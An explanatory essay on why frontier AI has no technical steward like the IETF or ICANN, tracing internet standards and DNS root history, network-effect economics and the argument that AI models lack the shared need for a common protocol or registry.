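# Why frontier AI has no technical steward like the IETF or ICANN

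## What are the IETF and ICANN, and what is frontier AI?

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) and the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) are private bodies that keep the internet working as a single network. The IETF is an open group of volunteer engineers who write most of the internet's protocols, the published rules that let independently built systems exchange data. ICANN is a Californian non-profit that coordinates domain names and the top-level pools of internet numbers. Neither has a state's power to compel, but nearly every network follows both. Each is a technical steward, meaning a body that maintains a field's shared technical rules or records and that people follow mainly because its work is useful.

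Frontier AI means the AI models that are among the most generally capable at a given time. A few companies build them, and no technical steward coordinates the field. People who worked on the internet's institutions often propose them as a template for AI. Charles Mok, a veteran of ICANN's committees, doubts that the template fits. He also observes in CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?* that the interest is mostly one-sided, since many people in AI governance have never heard of ICANN.

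### The first Requests for Comments

The internet grew out of ARPANET, a US Defense Department network that began linking research computers in late 1969. The department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) hired a contractor to build the switches that moved the data, but nobody had settled what the computers at either end would send one another. The first four sites, three in California and one in Utah, ran four different kinds of computer, and the number of bits in a byte varied among them.

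The problem fell to graduate students and junior staff at those sites, who called themselves the Network Working Group. Steve Crocker, a student in the group, recalls in Flanagan's *Fifty Years of RFCs* that they had no charter or leader and expected somebody senior to take over, but nobody did. In the spring of 1969 they decided to write their discussions down. Crocker lost sleep over whether the notes would seem to claim authority the group did not have, so he set two ground rules: anyone could say anything, and nothing was official. He labelled the notes "Request for Comments", or RFCs. When one participant's institution wanted to review his notes before release, Crocker resolved the problem by declaring that they were not publications. Anyone could write or read an RFC for free. The numbering has since passed 9,000, and the series now contains the internet's official standards.

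The group's first protocol was designed for one uniform network. By the early 1970s DARPA was also building radio and satellite networks, which had different packet sizes, delays and ways of failing. The old protocol could not join these networks, but two new ones could. The Internet Protocol (IP) addresses packets and routes them from network to network, and the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) turns them into a reliable stream. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) dates the pair to September 1981. ARPANET's managers switched the old protocol off permanently on 1 January 1983, which they could do because one government department owned the network.

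The IETF dates from a meeting of 21 people in San Diego on 16 January 1986. All of them had some tie to the US government, according to The Register's *Happy 30th birthday, IETF* (2016). In a message quoted by Brian Carpenter (2026), Mike StJohns recalls that the meeting belonged to an existing task force. He also recalls that on the second day a visitor explained that the internet's senior technical board had split the group in two, one for engineering and one for architecture. The engineering group became the IETF. Federal agencies supported it at first, and since 1993 it has operated under the Internet Society, a non-profit association. Governments have no seats in it and send no delegations.

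### TCP/IP against OSI

For most of the 1980s, the Open Systems Interconnection model (OSI), rather than the internet's protocols, was the official plan for the future of networking. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and a committee of national telephone administrations, now part of the UN's International Telecommunication Union, were developing OSI as a complete set of network standards. IEEE Spectrum's *OSI* traces the plan to the late 1970s. The European Community, the national telephone monopolies and large manufacturers such as IBM and DEC endorsed it. Even in the United States, the Commerce Department backed a directive that required OSI on the computers the government bought, according to the Internet Hall of Fame (2015).

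Delegates to the OSI committees, who came from national standards bodies, negotiated full specifications over several years before anyone had built the systems. The internet's engineers expected a proposal to come with a working implementation, and revised the specification as they tested it. Bucknall and colleagues attribute much of OSI's failure to this difference, arguing that reconciling so many interests made the specifications so complex that independent makers struggled to build systems that worked together. Universities and research laboratories had meanwhile adopted TCP/IP, and by the early 1990s many of the ISO committees were conducting their own business over TCP/IP email. After the World Wide Web took off in 1993, nobody could realistically displace the older protocols, and governments gradually abandoned their OSI mandates. A few pieces of OSI survive, including the X.509 certificate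 format that secure websites still use.

The historian Andrew Russell argues in *The Internet and the Advantages of Autocratic Design, 1970s–1990s* (2014) that the OSI process was in an important sense more open than the internet's, because the internet's designers had only one customer to satisfy, the US Defense Department. This is Andrew Sullivan's summary of Russell's case, quoted in Dave Crocker's *A revolution in Internet point-of-view* (2026). Many internet engineers instead see the internet's success over OSI as a victory of open volunteers over closed officialdom. The Hall of Fame's account is friendly to the internet side but supports part of Russell's case, crediting the outcome partly to DARPA and the National Science Foundation, which kept funding the internet throughout the 1980s.

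### How the IETF decides

In 1992 David Clark, one of the internet's architects, told an IETF meeting that the group rejected "kings, presidents and voting" and believed in "rough consensus and running code". This is still a fairly good description of its procedure. The IETF has no members. Anyone can join a working group's mailing list, and participants speak as individuals even when an employer pays for their time. There are nearly 8,000 participants and more than 100 working groups.

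New work starts with an Internet-Draft, a proposal that anyone may post. If a working group adopts the draft, its members debate and revise it, conducting all official business on the mailing list. Each group has a charter that defines what it may work on. *An Unofficial Guide to Participating in the IETF* explains that an area director, who oversees the groups in one technical field, appoints the chairs. The area directors form the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which must approve a finished draft before professional editors publish it as an RFC. Manufacturers and network operators may then implement or ignore it.

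The IETF has no membership list, so nobody could say who would be entitled to vote. The chair looks for rough consensus instead, which *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains. Suppose a group must choose between two data formats. If the chair asks whether everyone is happy with format A, and then asks the same about format B, both questions will draw objections, and the chair may conclude that the group is deadlocked. Resnick recommends asking whether anyone *cannot live with* format A, and why. That question separates matters of taste from real defects. The group must then address each defect, either by changing the design or by giving reasons for leaving it alone. The chair can then declare rough consensus, even if the objector is still unhappy.

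The number of supporters therefore matters little, and Resnick illustrates this with two hard cases. In the first, a hundred people support a protocol, but a handful object that it will congest the network and has no way to back off. If nobody answers the objection, there is no consensus. In the second, about five experts have agreed on a well-tested algorithm, but a colleague prefers his own and recruits a hundred people, mostly from his company, to write in support of it. The chair asks each of them for a technical reason, and none replies. The chair can still find rough consensus for the experts' choice. Resnick concedes that this would be about the hardest call a chair could make, and that an appeal against it would be very hard to decide.

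Humming follows from the same thinking. A chair who wants to gauge opinion at a meeting may ask people to hum for one option and then for the other. Because hums are hard to count, they help the chair decide where to begin the discussion without suggesting that a majority has settled it. Resnick wrote partly because it worried him that participants had begun to treat hums as anonymous votes and that chairs were letting majorities decide.

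All this leaves much to the judgement of chairs, and so to the area directors who appoint them. *IAB, IESG, IETF Trust, and IETF LLC Selection, Confirmation, and Recall Process*, edited by Kucherawy, Hinden and Livingood, sets the rules for the nominating committee that fills the IETF's leadership posts. The committee's ten voting members are volunteers drawn at random, and no more than two may come from the same employer. Each year they choose people for about half the seats on the IESG and on the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), which has general oversight of the RFC series. The IAB must confirm the choices for the IESG, and the Internet Society's trustees must confirm those for the IAB.

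The July 2026 draw shows how far the engineers go to prevent tampering. On 8 July the committee's chair announced, in the IETF's *NomCom 2026-2027 Volunteer Selection Process* (2026), that the random input would come from four named lotteries in New Zealand, the United States, Europe and Western Australia, none of which had yet held its draw. Once the results were out, the chair joined the numbers into one string and ran it, with a counter, through a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into an unpredictable number of fixed length. The chair then divided that number by the count of volunteers still in the pool, which began at 168, and the remainder determined the next name. Anyone with the list and the lottery results can repeat the calculation. The IETF's *NomCom 2026-2027 Confirmed 9/10 Volunteers* (2026) lists thirteen people in the order they were drawn. Five worked for Huawei,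 the Chinese equipment maker. The chair kept the first two of them and passed over the other three, so filling ten places took thirteen names.

Participants can also remove a leader before their term ends. Twenty people who qualify for the nominating committee, again with no more than two per employer, may petition for a recall. The Internet Society's president must then appoint a chair for a recall committee and may not judge the merits of the petition. The committee's members are chosen by the same random method. The committee hears from the leader, and removal requires three quarters of the votes cast.

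Bucknall and colleagues note that people dispute how open this is in practice. Mailing lists are free, but meetings charge a fee. The IETF (2026) recorded 1,224 people on site and 555 online at its Vienna meeting in July 2026. The cheapest ordinary week pass cost $950 before tax and travel, or $270 for remote attendance, according to the IETF's price list (2026), though the organisation can reduce the fee for people who cannot pay. Eligibility for the nominating committee depends largely on attendance. The RFC Editor's *BCP 10, RFC 9389 on Nominating Committee Eligibility* (2023) announced a revision that widened the criteria, and online attendance now counts. Even so, an engineer whose employer pays for several meetings a year has a much easier path to influence than one who follows the mailing lists in their spare time.

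### Names, numbers and the root zone

Besides common protocols, a network needs someone to keep lists of who holds each address and domain name. If two machines on the public internet use the same address, traffic goes to the wrong place, and a domain name is of little use if it leads different people to different places.

Jon Postel mostly did this job for a quarter of a century. He took over the RFCs in 1971, when Crocker left UCLA for a job at ARPA. In December 1972 an RFC proposed a formal registry of socket numbers, which identify the service a message is for. The registry would be run by a "czar", and Postel took that role. He later moved to the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, where he and a few colleagues did the work under government contracts. The work came to be called the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), but for years IANA was more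 a set of duties than an organisation.

The early network kept its host names in a single file, which every site copied from a computer at the research institute SRI. As the network grew, the file became unmanageable, and in 1983 engineers designed the Domain Name System to replace it. The system is organized as a tree. The root zone, at the top, is a file small enough to send by email. It lists every top-level domain (.com, .org, .uk and more than 1,400 others) with the names and addresses of the servers that hold the next level down. Whoever edits this list decides which top-level domains exist for practically everyone online.

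Domain names became valuable in the 1990s. Network Solutions held the exclusive right to register names in .com, and from 1995 it charged $50 a year for each. Trademark owners and foreign governments began to ask who was in charge. In January 1998 Postel asked eight of the twelve organisations that ran root servers to copy the root zone from his machine instead of Network Solutions', and all eight did. US officials objected, and within about a week he had reversed the change and described it as a test.

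The Clinton administration wanted a private body to take over the job, and in June 1998 the Commerce Department invited one to come forward. ICANN incorporated in California that September. Postel, who had helped to plan it and was to be its chief technical officer, died in October. In CircleID's *Internet, Artificial Intelligence and the UN*, Wolfgang Kleinwächter credits ICANN with pioneering the "multistakeholder" model, in which companies, engineers, civil society groups and governments share in making policy. ICANN also has an income, which is unusual among such bodies. Mok points out that registries can charge for domain names because each name must lead to one place, and part of the money goes to ICANN every year.

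ICANN took another eighteen years to become independent of the US government. It performed the IANA functions under a contract with the Commerce Department. ICANN's staff checked each request to change the root zone, a department official authorised it, and Verisign, which had bought Network Solutions, edited the file and distributed it. In March 2014 the department announced that it would give up its role, on condition that no government or intergovernmental body took its place. The internet's technical and policy communities spent two years on a plan that included new powers to remove ICANN's board. Four US states sued to stop the handover, a federal judge refused to block it, and the contract lapsed on 1 October 2016. An ICANN affiliate now does the IANA work, and Verisign still publishes the file, under an agreement with ICANN. Kleinwächter regards the years since the handover as proof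 that the technical community can be left to run the system day to day, though he sat on ICANN's board from 2013 to 2015 and so is not a neutral observer.

### One lookup, from the root down

Suppose someone in Nairobi types www.ietf.org into a browser. The browser needs a numerical IP address, so the computer sends the name to a resolver, a server run by an internet provider or a public service. If the resolver has no stored answer, it queries one of the thirteen root servers, whose addresses come with the resolver's software. Each root server is really a large set of machines around the world holding identical copies of the root zone. The root server has no record of www.ietf.org, so it returns only a list of the servers for .org.

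The resolver then queries one of those. The non-profit Public Interest Registry manages .org, and its server returns the names of the servers responsible for ietf.org. The resolver queries one of these to get the address, and the browser connects. This usually takes a fraction of a second. Most lookups are even shorter because resolvers store the answers they receive, and they may keep the referral to .org for two days.

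Several bodies each handle a small part of this. The IETF defined the format of the queries and replies. ICANN coordinates the root zone entry that points to .org and has a contract with the registry that runs .org. IANA allocates large blocks of addresses to five regional registries, which pass smaller blocks to networks, so no two networks hold the same block. The owner of ietf.org controls everything below that name. Nobody in the chain has approved what is on the page. Operators all start from the same root although nothing forces them to, and the reason has more to do with authority than with engineering.

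### What a frontier model is

Mok remarks that most people see AI as an application that runs on the internet, and opening a chatbot does begin with a lookup like the one above. The chatbot connects the user to a model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text, and often images or sound, and produces a continuation. The function's behavior depends on its weights, which are numbers learned in training. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more.

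Training starts with weights that are close to random. The developer feeds the model enormous amounts of text and has it predict each next fragment. After each batch of predictions, a program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Over trillions of fragments, the model learns grammar, facts and considerable reasoning ability. The developer then trains it further on examples of good answers, on human judgements of the model's own answers, and on tasks such as programming and mathematics where software can check the result and reward success. The arithmetic required for training, and by extension the specialised chips that perform it, is called compute. A frontier developer uses tens of thousands of these chips for weeks or months at a time.

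Training produces a file of weights. Anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model, so most frontier developers keep the file on servers they control. Customers send text through an app or a programming interface (API) and get an answer back, but they never receive the weights. The company decides how much to disclose about its training methods. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, though its training data and methods may stay secret. At the end of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead the field. Meta and several Chinese companies, including Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, also build highly capable models, and the Chinese developers publish the weights of many of theirs.

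The Defense Department paid for most of the early internet. Steve Crocker thinks this mattered to the RFCs because almost everyone on ARPANET had a government sponsor, so there was little competition and no reason to raise money by selling documents. Bucknall and colleagues contrast that history with today's protocols for connecting AI agents, which companies have funded almost entirely by themselves. The contrast is sharper for frontier models, because private investors and technology companies' profits pay for the training runs, and the developers intend to earn the money back by charging customers to use the models.

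## Why do networks follow bodies that cannot compel them?

Networks follow the IETF and ICANN mostly because other networks do. A protocol becomes more valuable to each operator as it reaches more people, which economists call a network effect. This effect can keep people on a common standard even when they know of a better one.

### The cost of moving alone

Suppose 100 people use two messaging protocols, 90 on an older one and ten on a newer one, and nobody can send messages between the two. Each person a user can reach is worth 1 to her. The newer protocol is better designed, which is worth an extra 20 to each of its users. A user of the older protocol can reach 89 others, so she gets 89. If she switches alone, she can reach ten people and gets 10 + 20 = 30. She stays, and so does everyone else who does the same sum, although each person would get 99 + 20 = 119 if everyone used the newer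 protocol.

Once the newer protocol has 40 users, the next person gets 60 by joining them and 59 by staying, and everyone after that has a reason to move. But thirty people have to move at a loss first, and the earliest of them loses 59. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, call this reluctance "excess inertia" and explain that early adopters bear a disproportionate share of the temporary losses from incompatibility. They add that the opposite can also happen, when a migration already under way strands the people who stayed behind.

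Farrell and Saloner (1985) found in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* that firms can get stuck on an inferior standard when they are unsure what the others want. Firms with identical preferences and full information do not get stuck, because each can count on the rest to follow. A standards body can therefore help even if it has no power to enforce its standards. If the engineers of every large manufacturer have argued over a specification in public and then agreed to it, each manufacturer has a fair idea of what the others will build.

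Counting every connection as worth 1, an assumption known as Metcalfe's law, probably exaggerates the pull of a large network. Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, prefer a model in which the value to each user grows only with the logarithm of the network's size, so a network of 90 is worth about twice as much to a user as a network of ten, rather than nine times. Manufacturers can also support two protocols at once, at some expense. A rival protocol can therefore win if it is sufficiently better, as TCP/IP did on ARPANET, although ARPANET had a single owner that could order the change.

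This gives the body that writes the common specification influence without formal authority. Bucknall and colleagues describe it as soft power, in that anyone may depart from the standard but few find it worthwhile. In *Internet Fragmentation, Political Structuring, and Organizational Concentration in Transnational Engineering Networks*, Weyrauch and Winzen (2021) add that no treaty underpins the arrangement. They argue that it lasts as long as it works well enough to persuade enough governments to block attempts to replace it. Companies have their own reason to take part, since a firm whose design becomes the standard avoids the expense of switching to a competitor's.

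### Why there is one root

Domain names involve a stricter form of the same problem. Two protocols can coexist if some machines understand both, but a name that leads to two places is ambiguous. The Internet Architecture Board's *IAB Technical Comment on the Unique DNS Root* (2000), published as RFC 2826, explains that if there were several public roots, customers of different internet providers could click on the same link and arrive at different sites. A computer looking up a name accepts the first matching answer and cannot tell that another authority would have given a different one.

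The board considered whether two authorities could share one domain. They might agree, for instance, that one assigns names with an odd number of characters and the other assigns names with an even number. This would work only because both had accepted a single set of rules, so there would still be one name space. Authorities that do not cooperate cannot avoid assigning the same name to different people.

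People can set up alternative roots, and some have. A resolver's operator can change the root server addresses in its software, so, as the Internet Architecture Board acknowledged, each operator in effect chooses which servers to use as the root. In the 1990s, a company called AlterNIC offered an enlarged root with a few dozen extra top-level domains and sold names at half the incumbent's price, according to APNIC Labs' *DNS Evolution*. Its founder, Eugene Kashpureff, also diverted visitors from Network Solutions' website to his own and was convicted on charges related to wire fraud. The Open Root Server Network (ORSN), a European project, ran separate servers but added no top-level domains, so its users got the same answers as everyone else, according to an article on CircleID.

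In a network operators' mailing-list thread titled *RFC 2826 IAB Technical Comment on the Unique DNS Root*, a critic suggested that the Internet Architecture Board (IAB) should have called its paper a political comment. He wrote that several alternative roots were running at the time and that a member of ICANN's own board used one, yet the internet had not collapsed. An engineer who had sat on the IAB answered that its members had not discussed politics at all.

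The critic was right that a second root is feasible. It does little harm while few people use it, and few people use it because a name sold there works only for its subscribers, so buying one is like joining the ten-member network. Names become ambiguous when both roots contain the same top-level domain. ICANN added .biz to the official root in 2001, although an alternative root already had its own .biz. Almost everybody's resolver used ICANN's version, and the people who had bought the earlier names had no remedy.

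### What Postel's redirection showed

Root server operators also choose where to copy the root zone from, which is why Postel could redirect eight of them in January 1998. Participants in a mailing-list thread, *Jon Postel's papers*, recall that he approached them one at a time, starting with those most likely to agree. His machine held the same data as Network Solutions', so internet users noticed nothing. The next operator he asked, possibly the US Army, told Network Solutions. The company alerted Ira Magaziner, the White House adviser on internet policy, who had an angry phone call with Postel and his university's lawyers around 30 January. There was also a threat to involve the FBI, according to CircleID's *How did we get here* (2016).

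People who knew Postel still dispute the suspicion that he was trying to seize control. Carpenter (2025), in *Jon Postel's papers*, endorses another engineer's recollection that the exercise was meant to prove that moving the root was simple and a matter of trust. A participant in another thread, *DNS root redirection test*, recalls that Network Solutions' representatives had talked openly about breaking away, and sees the redirection as a rehearsal in case they did. However, Simon (2002), who obtained Postel's messages, notes in *anyone remember when the root servers were hi-jacked* that Postel used the word "test" in his press statement and in the order ending the exercise, but not in the order that began it.

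US officials were also divided. *History of unannounced changes to the DNS core* (Donelan, 2003) collects press reports, including one in which Becky Burr of the Commerce Department complained that nobody had consulted the US government. But Magaziner told Tech Monitor that Postel had been within his rights.

Whatever Postel intended, the operators moved the root because he asked them to and they trusted him. No contract with him required it, and Network Solutions' contract with the government did not stop them. They moved it back when he asked again, after officials of the government that paid for his work had pressured him. The root depended on the operators' consent, but a state could still put pressure on the person they chose to follow. When the Los Angeles Times asked Postel in February who would choose between the competing plans for the domain name system, he said that only a plan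 that "essentially everyone agrees to" could work (*Net's Numbers Man Surveys the Domains*).

### Where ICANN's contracts bind

Compliance with IETF standards is still voluntary. The IETF does not certify products or check whether they comply, and a manufacturer that ignores an RFC risks only that its equipment will not work with other manufacturers' equipment.

ICANN has a contract with each registry that runs a generic top-level domain, such as .com or .org, and with each registrar, a company that sells names in those domains to the public. The contracts require these companies to pay fees, keep backup copies of their records and follow policies that ICANN's community has adopted. One policy requires anyone who registers a generic domain name to accept arbitration if a trademark owner complains, and a registrant who loses the case may have to give up the name. ICANN can also expel a company.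 In 2007 it withdrew the accreditation of RegisterFly, a registrar whose customers were losing control of their domains, and transferred their names to a competitor.

A registry accepts these terms because almost no one can reach its names unless the root zone lists its top-level domain. The contracts are legally binding, but they are valuable to registries because millions of resolver operators use ICANN's root without having signed anything. If those operators moved to another root, ICANN could still sue a registry for breach of contract, but it would have little to offer registries.

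Country domains are mostly outside this system. The organisations that run .uk, .de or .ru hold their places in the root because of a list of country codes, and most have no contract with ICANN comparable to a generic registry's. On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked ICANN to revoke .ru and the other Russian top-level domains and to shut down root servers in Russia. He argued that the Russian state was using the internet for propaganda and cyberattacks. ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, refused two days later, saying that ICANN had no power to impose sanctions, that its policies did not allow it to disconnect a country's domain at another country's request, and that taking sides would destroy the trust its work relied on.

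Ukraine's supporters could fairly say that this neutrality protects an aggressor, but revoking .ru might have accomplished little inside Russia. A 2019 law had already provided for a national domain name system that could run separately from the global one, and Russian providers could have used a copy of the root zone that still included .ru. Other governments would have learned that the safety of their own domains depended on their standing with ICANN, and some would have prepared their own copies. ICANN can keep a single root partly because it rarely uses the power that the root appears to give it.

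### Upgrades that mostly benefit somebody else

A network gains from joining a common protocol, but it may not gain from adopting a security upgrade. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which addresses they can reach, and its designers included no way to check these announcements. In February 2008 Pakistan Telecom, which was trying to block YouTube in Pakistan, announced some of YouTube's addresses as its own. Other networks accepted the announcement, and much of the world lost access to the site for about two hours. When an operator filters out false announcements, a large part of the benefit goes to neighbouring networks, because the filter stops the announcements from spreading to them.

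Suppose ten networks exchange traffic and each can install such a filter for 5. Each filter is worth 1 to every network, including the one that paid for it. A single filter gives the group 10 of benefit at a cost of 5, but the network that installs it receives only 1 and so loses 4. If all ten install filters, each receives 10, pays 5 and comes out 5 ahead. But any one of them could do better by dropping out, because it would still receive 9 from the other filters and pay nothing.

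The owner of a filter gives up 5 and gets back 1, however many others have adopted one. There is therefore no tipping point, unlike in the messaging example, where 40 users were enough to get everyone else to adopt. Agreement that the upgrade is a good idea does not help.

Real upgrades often combine the two problems. Ozment and Schechter give the example of signed email. Bob has started to check signatures, and he receives an unsigned message that appears to come from Alice. If Alice signs all her mail, the message is a forgery, but if she has never adopted signatures, it may be genuine. Bob does not know whether she has adopted them. Accepting unsigned mail would make checking almost useless, but rejecting it would cut him off from everyone who has not upgraded. Trammell (2018), in *Optional Security Is Not An Option*, also blames the base-rate fallacy. When attacks are rare, most failed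 checks come from configuration mistakes, so an operator who enforces the checks will mainly block legitimate traffic.

Bucknall and colleagues compiled the record for four upgrades. IPv6 ran into trouble similar to that of the security upgrades, though its main purpose is to provide vastly more addresses than the older IPv4.

| Upgrade | What it does | Standard published | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
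| IPv6 | Replaces IPv4 and its limited supply of addresses | 1998 | About 50% of users in 2026 |
| HTTPS | Encrypts traffic between browser and website | 2000 | Half of the most popular sites still used unencrypted HTTP by default in 2017; now widespread |
| DNSSEC | Adds signatures to domain name records so that resolvers can detect forgeries | 2005 | Single-digit percentage in 2026 |
| RPKI | Certifies which network may announce a block of addresses | 2012 | Only recently reached 50% coverage |

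IPv6 is not compatible with IPv4, so early adopters had to pay for the new system and keep the old one running to reach everyone else. Signing a domain with DNSSEC achieves little unless resolvers check the signature, and resolvers gain little from checking while most domains are unsigned. In both cases, engineers had finished a working design many years before most networks used it.

HTTPS is the one that became widely adopted. For more than a decade, sites used it mainly on payment pages, where the card industry's rules required it. Other sites had to buy a certificate, which even experienced administrators found difficult to install. *Measuring HTTPS adoption on the web* (Barnes, King and colleagues, 2017) describes long efforts by engineers and browser vendors to spread encryption through outreach, developer tools and changes to browsers. Bucknall and colleagues credit three developments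 in particular. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate issuer, offered free certificates and automated most of the installation. Browsers began to warn people who visited unencrypted sites. The US government told all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016.

In terms of the ten-network example, Let's Encrypt cut the price of adopting from 5 to nearly nothing, while browser warnings penalised anyone who did not adopt. The federal order required one large group to adopt. Ozment and Schechter had described these kinds of remedy in 2006, along with bundling an upgrade with something the adopter already wants and starting inside a large organisation that can benefit on its own. They note that companies first bought fax machines to connect their own offices. They also considered having the winners compensate the losers, but the gains are usually spread across too many people for anyone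 to collect the money.

The IETF wrote the standards for HTTPS, but it could not subsidise certificates, put warnings in people's browsers or give orders to federal agencies. Its authority is strong only when a standard benefits its adopters enough to justify the effort of following it.

### Complaints about the two bodies

Bodies without formal power can still misuse their influence, and critics of both bodies say the people affected have too little recourse. ICANN's bylaws provide for an Independent Review Process, in which outside arbitrators decide whether ICANN has broken its own rules. Sophia Bekele, who applied to run .africa, argues in CircleID's *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory* that winning such a case often achieves nothing. Her company won in 2015, when a panel found that ICANN's board had violated its bylaws, but a rival applicant with the African Union's support got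 the domain. When she sued, the courts held her to her company's earlier statement that it could not go to court. Another company won a review over .inc, .llc and .llp and recovered $235,000 in fees, but ICANN still denied its applications. A case about .persiangulf ended in January 2026 after eleven years, when it emerged that the claimant had been legally dissolved since 2018.

Bekele has an obvious interest in the matter, but Charles Mok, whom she was criticising, accepted her examples in his reply. He defended ICANN more narrowly, writing that its treatment of civil society was imperfect but that civil society had a place there from the beginning, which it has not had in AI governance. The panels also ruled against ICANN in public. Their weakness is that a company can spend millions on lawyers and prove a breach of procedure without being awarded the domain.

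Complaints about the IETF concern who does the work. *The Web We Weave* (Khare, Karan and colleagues, 2022) analysed 2.1 million mailing-list messages from 2000 to 2019 and ranked participants by how much they connected others in the discussion. The top 10% sent almost 44% of the messages, and from 2010 onwards they wrote between 32% and 42% of each year's drafts. Of the 915 most influential authors in 2015–2019, 342 worked for ten organisations, and about 253 for Cisco, Huawei, Ericsson or Juniper. Weyrauch and Winzen found that six companies supplied over 35% of the authors on published RFCs as of 2018.

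Influence also seems to help a proposal get adopted. Working groups adopt only about a fifth of drafts, and Khare and colleagues found that drafts were more likely to be adopted if they had a well-connected author or one from Cisco or AT&T. This might reflect favouritism, or experienced engineers with generous employers might write better drafts. The study's statistical model predicted adoption only moderately well and cannot distinguish between these explanations.

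A reasonable answer to the charge of capture is that the leading companies compete with one another, come from the United States, Europe and China, and cannot carry a working group alone. The number of drafts written jointly by people from different organisations rose from 772 in 2000–2004 to 3,083 in 2015–2019. The network also became less dependent on its central figures. In the early 2000s, removing the top 5% of participants would have more than halved its largest connected group. By the late 2010s, the same effect would have required removing the top 15%. Funding also appears to be spread out, at least judging by the IETF's *Technical foundations* page, which lists rival equipment makers, network operators, domain registries, Netflix, Meta and Google among the supporters.

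More recent work makes the trend look less encouraging. *Two decades of IETF affiliations* (Zhang, McQuistin and colleagues, 2025) followed almost 74,000 participants from 2001 to 2023. The range of organisations taking part grew at first, then levelled off or shrank on measures such as meeting attendance and RFC authorship, although participation shifted from North American organisations towards European and Asian ones. Sodestream's *How Well Woven is the Web* (2026), which also covers the web's standards body, W3C, found that the community as a whole was getting smaller and producing fewer documents.

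Some participants object to the chairs' discretion rather than to the companies. The Register (2020) reported on an open letter whose signatories wanted to prevent chairs from acting unilaterally. They asked for two chairs in every working group, a two-year limit on their terms, and an end to area directors' sole control over removing them. The IETF already lets participants appeal a chair's decision to the area director, then to the steering group, and finally to the Internet Architecture Board. This limits chairs' power, but it favours people with the time and standing to pursue an appeal. Appeals also would not fix the confrontational working culture that, according to research cited by Bucknall and colleagues, keeps non-profit organisations out.

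### The four conditions

The history of the IETF and ICANN suggests that a technical steward depends on four conditions: participants share a need, outsiders can inspect the work, no single firm or state has control, and leaving puts a participant at a disadvantage.

The shared need must be for something people can get only through a common rule or record. Two operators who want to exchange packets must use the same protocol, and a registry's names are useful only if everyone looks them up in the same list. The body's authority extends only as far as this need. The IETF helps define how a film travels from Netflix to a television, but nobody expects it to decide which films Netflix should recommend. Wanting the same outcome is not enough, because all ten networks in the filter example want safer routing, but each can benefit from the others' filters without buying its own.

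Competitors can rely on one another's work when they can inspect it. An engineer at Huawei can use a specification drafted at Cisco because she can read it, implement it and test the result against other manufacturers' equipment. Root server operators could have compared Postel's copy of the root zone with Network Solutions' line by line. Without that check, they would have had to rely solely on the reputation of Postel, who died that October.

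Control has to be spread widely enough that rivals do not expect the steward to be used against them. Network Solutions held the master copy of the root and had a commercial interest in it, so talk of its breaking away alarmed engineers. The US government's role in the root gave other governments a standing grievance until 2016. Neither the IETF nor ICANN meets this condition perfectly, since a few large companies employ much of the IETF's talent and ICANN is still subject to Californian law. But both meet it well enough for Chinese and American companies to keep working in the same groups.

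Leaving must also mean losing something, or every lost argument would produce a new standard. The user who would give up 59 by changing protocol has good reason to stay and argue, and so does a government that dislikes ICANN. But the prospect of that loss keeps people with a bad steward as firmly as with a good one. Without the other conditions, the steward would have little more than a monopolist's hold over its customers, who could neither see how well it was doing its job nor do much if it was doing it badly.

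## Does frontier AI need a common protocol or a single registry?

The IETF and ICANN each met a need that no network could meet alone. The argument that frontier AI will not produce a comparable body has five steps:

1. A network that uses its own protocol cannot exchange data with other networks, so its owner has good reason to adopt a common one.
2. A model that shares nothing with its rivals still answers questions, and its developer can still sell it.
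3. A domain name must lead to one place, so everyone has to rely on a single list.
4. Nothing about a model has to be unique in that sense.
5. Frontier developers therefore lack both of the needs that led networks to follow the IETF and ICANN.

William Drake, a veteran of internet governance debates, made a similar case at the UN's Internet Governance Forum in June 2025. He warned against assuming a "functional demand" for international governance just because a technology exists and raises problems (Digital Watch transcript, *WS #187 Bridging Internet AI Governance From Theory to Practice*, 2025). States agreed on rules for radio because transmitters on the same frequency interfere with each other, and on telephone standards because calls had to pass between networks. They could fight over the details, but they all needed some agreement. Drake found it unclear which parts of AI create the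 same need, and he did not expect American and Chinese companies to join "an AI engineering task force and hum their support" for voluntary standards.

The IETF applies much the same test to its own work. When participants met in 2026 to decide whether to form a group on agent protocols, the questions on the IETF slides included whether the need for interoperability was clear and whether the IETF was the right venue.

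### Models that work alone

In the messaging example, a user stayed with the older protocol because she could reach more people there. If the two products were chatbots, their value to her would not depend on how many other people used them. If one chatbot were worth 20 more to each user, the first person to switch would gain the full 20 without waiting for anyone else. She could also keep both. A developer can therefore win customers by making its model better or cheaper, while compatibility with a rival's model would mostly make it easier for customers to leave.

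A popular model has some advantages of scale. Its developer has more revenue to spend on training and more examples of use to learn from, and more outside programmers build products on the model. But these advantages go to one company, which has no obvious reason to turn them into a standard that its competitors can use.

The history of networking weakens the first step of the argument. IBM and DEC introduced their own networking systems, SNA and DECnet, in the mid-1970s and sold them successfully for years, because many customers mainly wanted to connect their own computers. Incompatibility became a serious problem once those customers wanted to reach people outside. Frontier AI could be at a similar early stage, and if so, agents are the most likely thing to end it. Vint Cerf, who co-designed TCP/IP and works for Google, told the 2025 forum that a chain of agents could garble a request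 the way players garble a message in the game of telephone. He therefore wants agents to share a well-defined context when they interact. Companies have begun to write protocols for this purpose, but the protocols cover only the messages, so the models at either end can remain as different and as secret as before.

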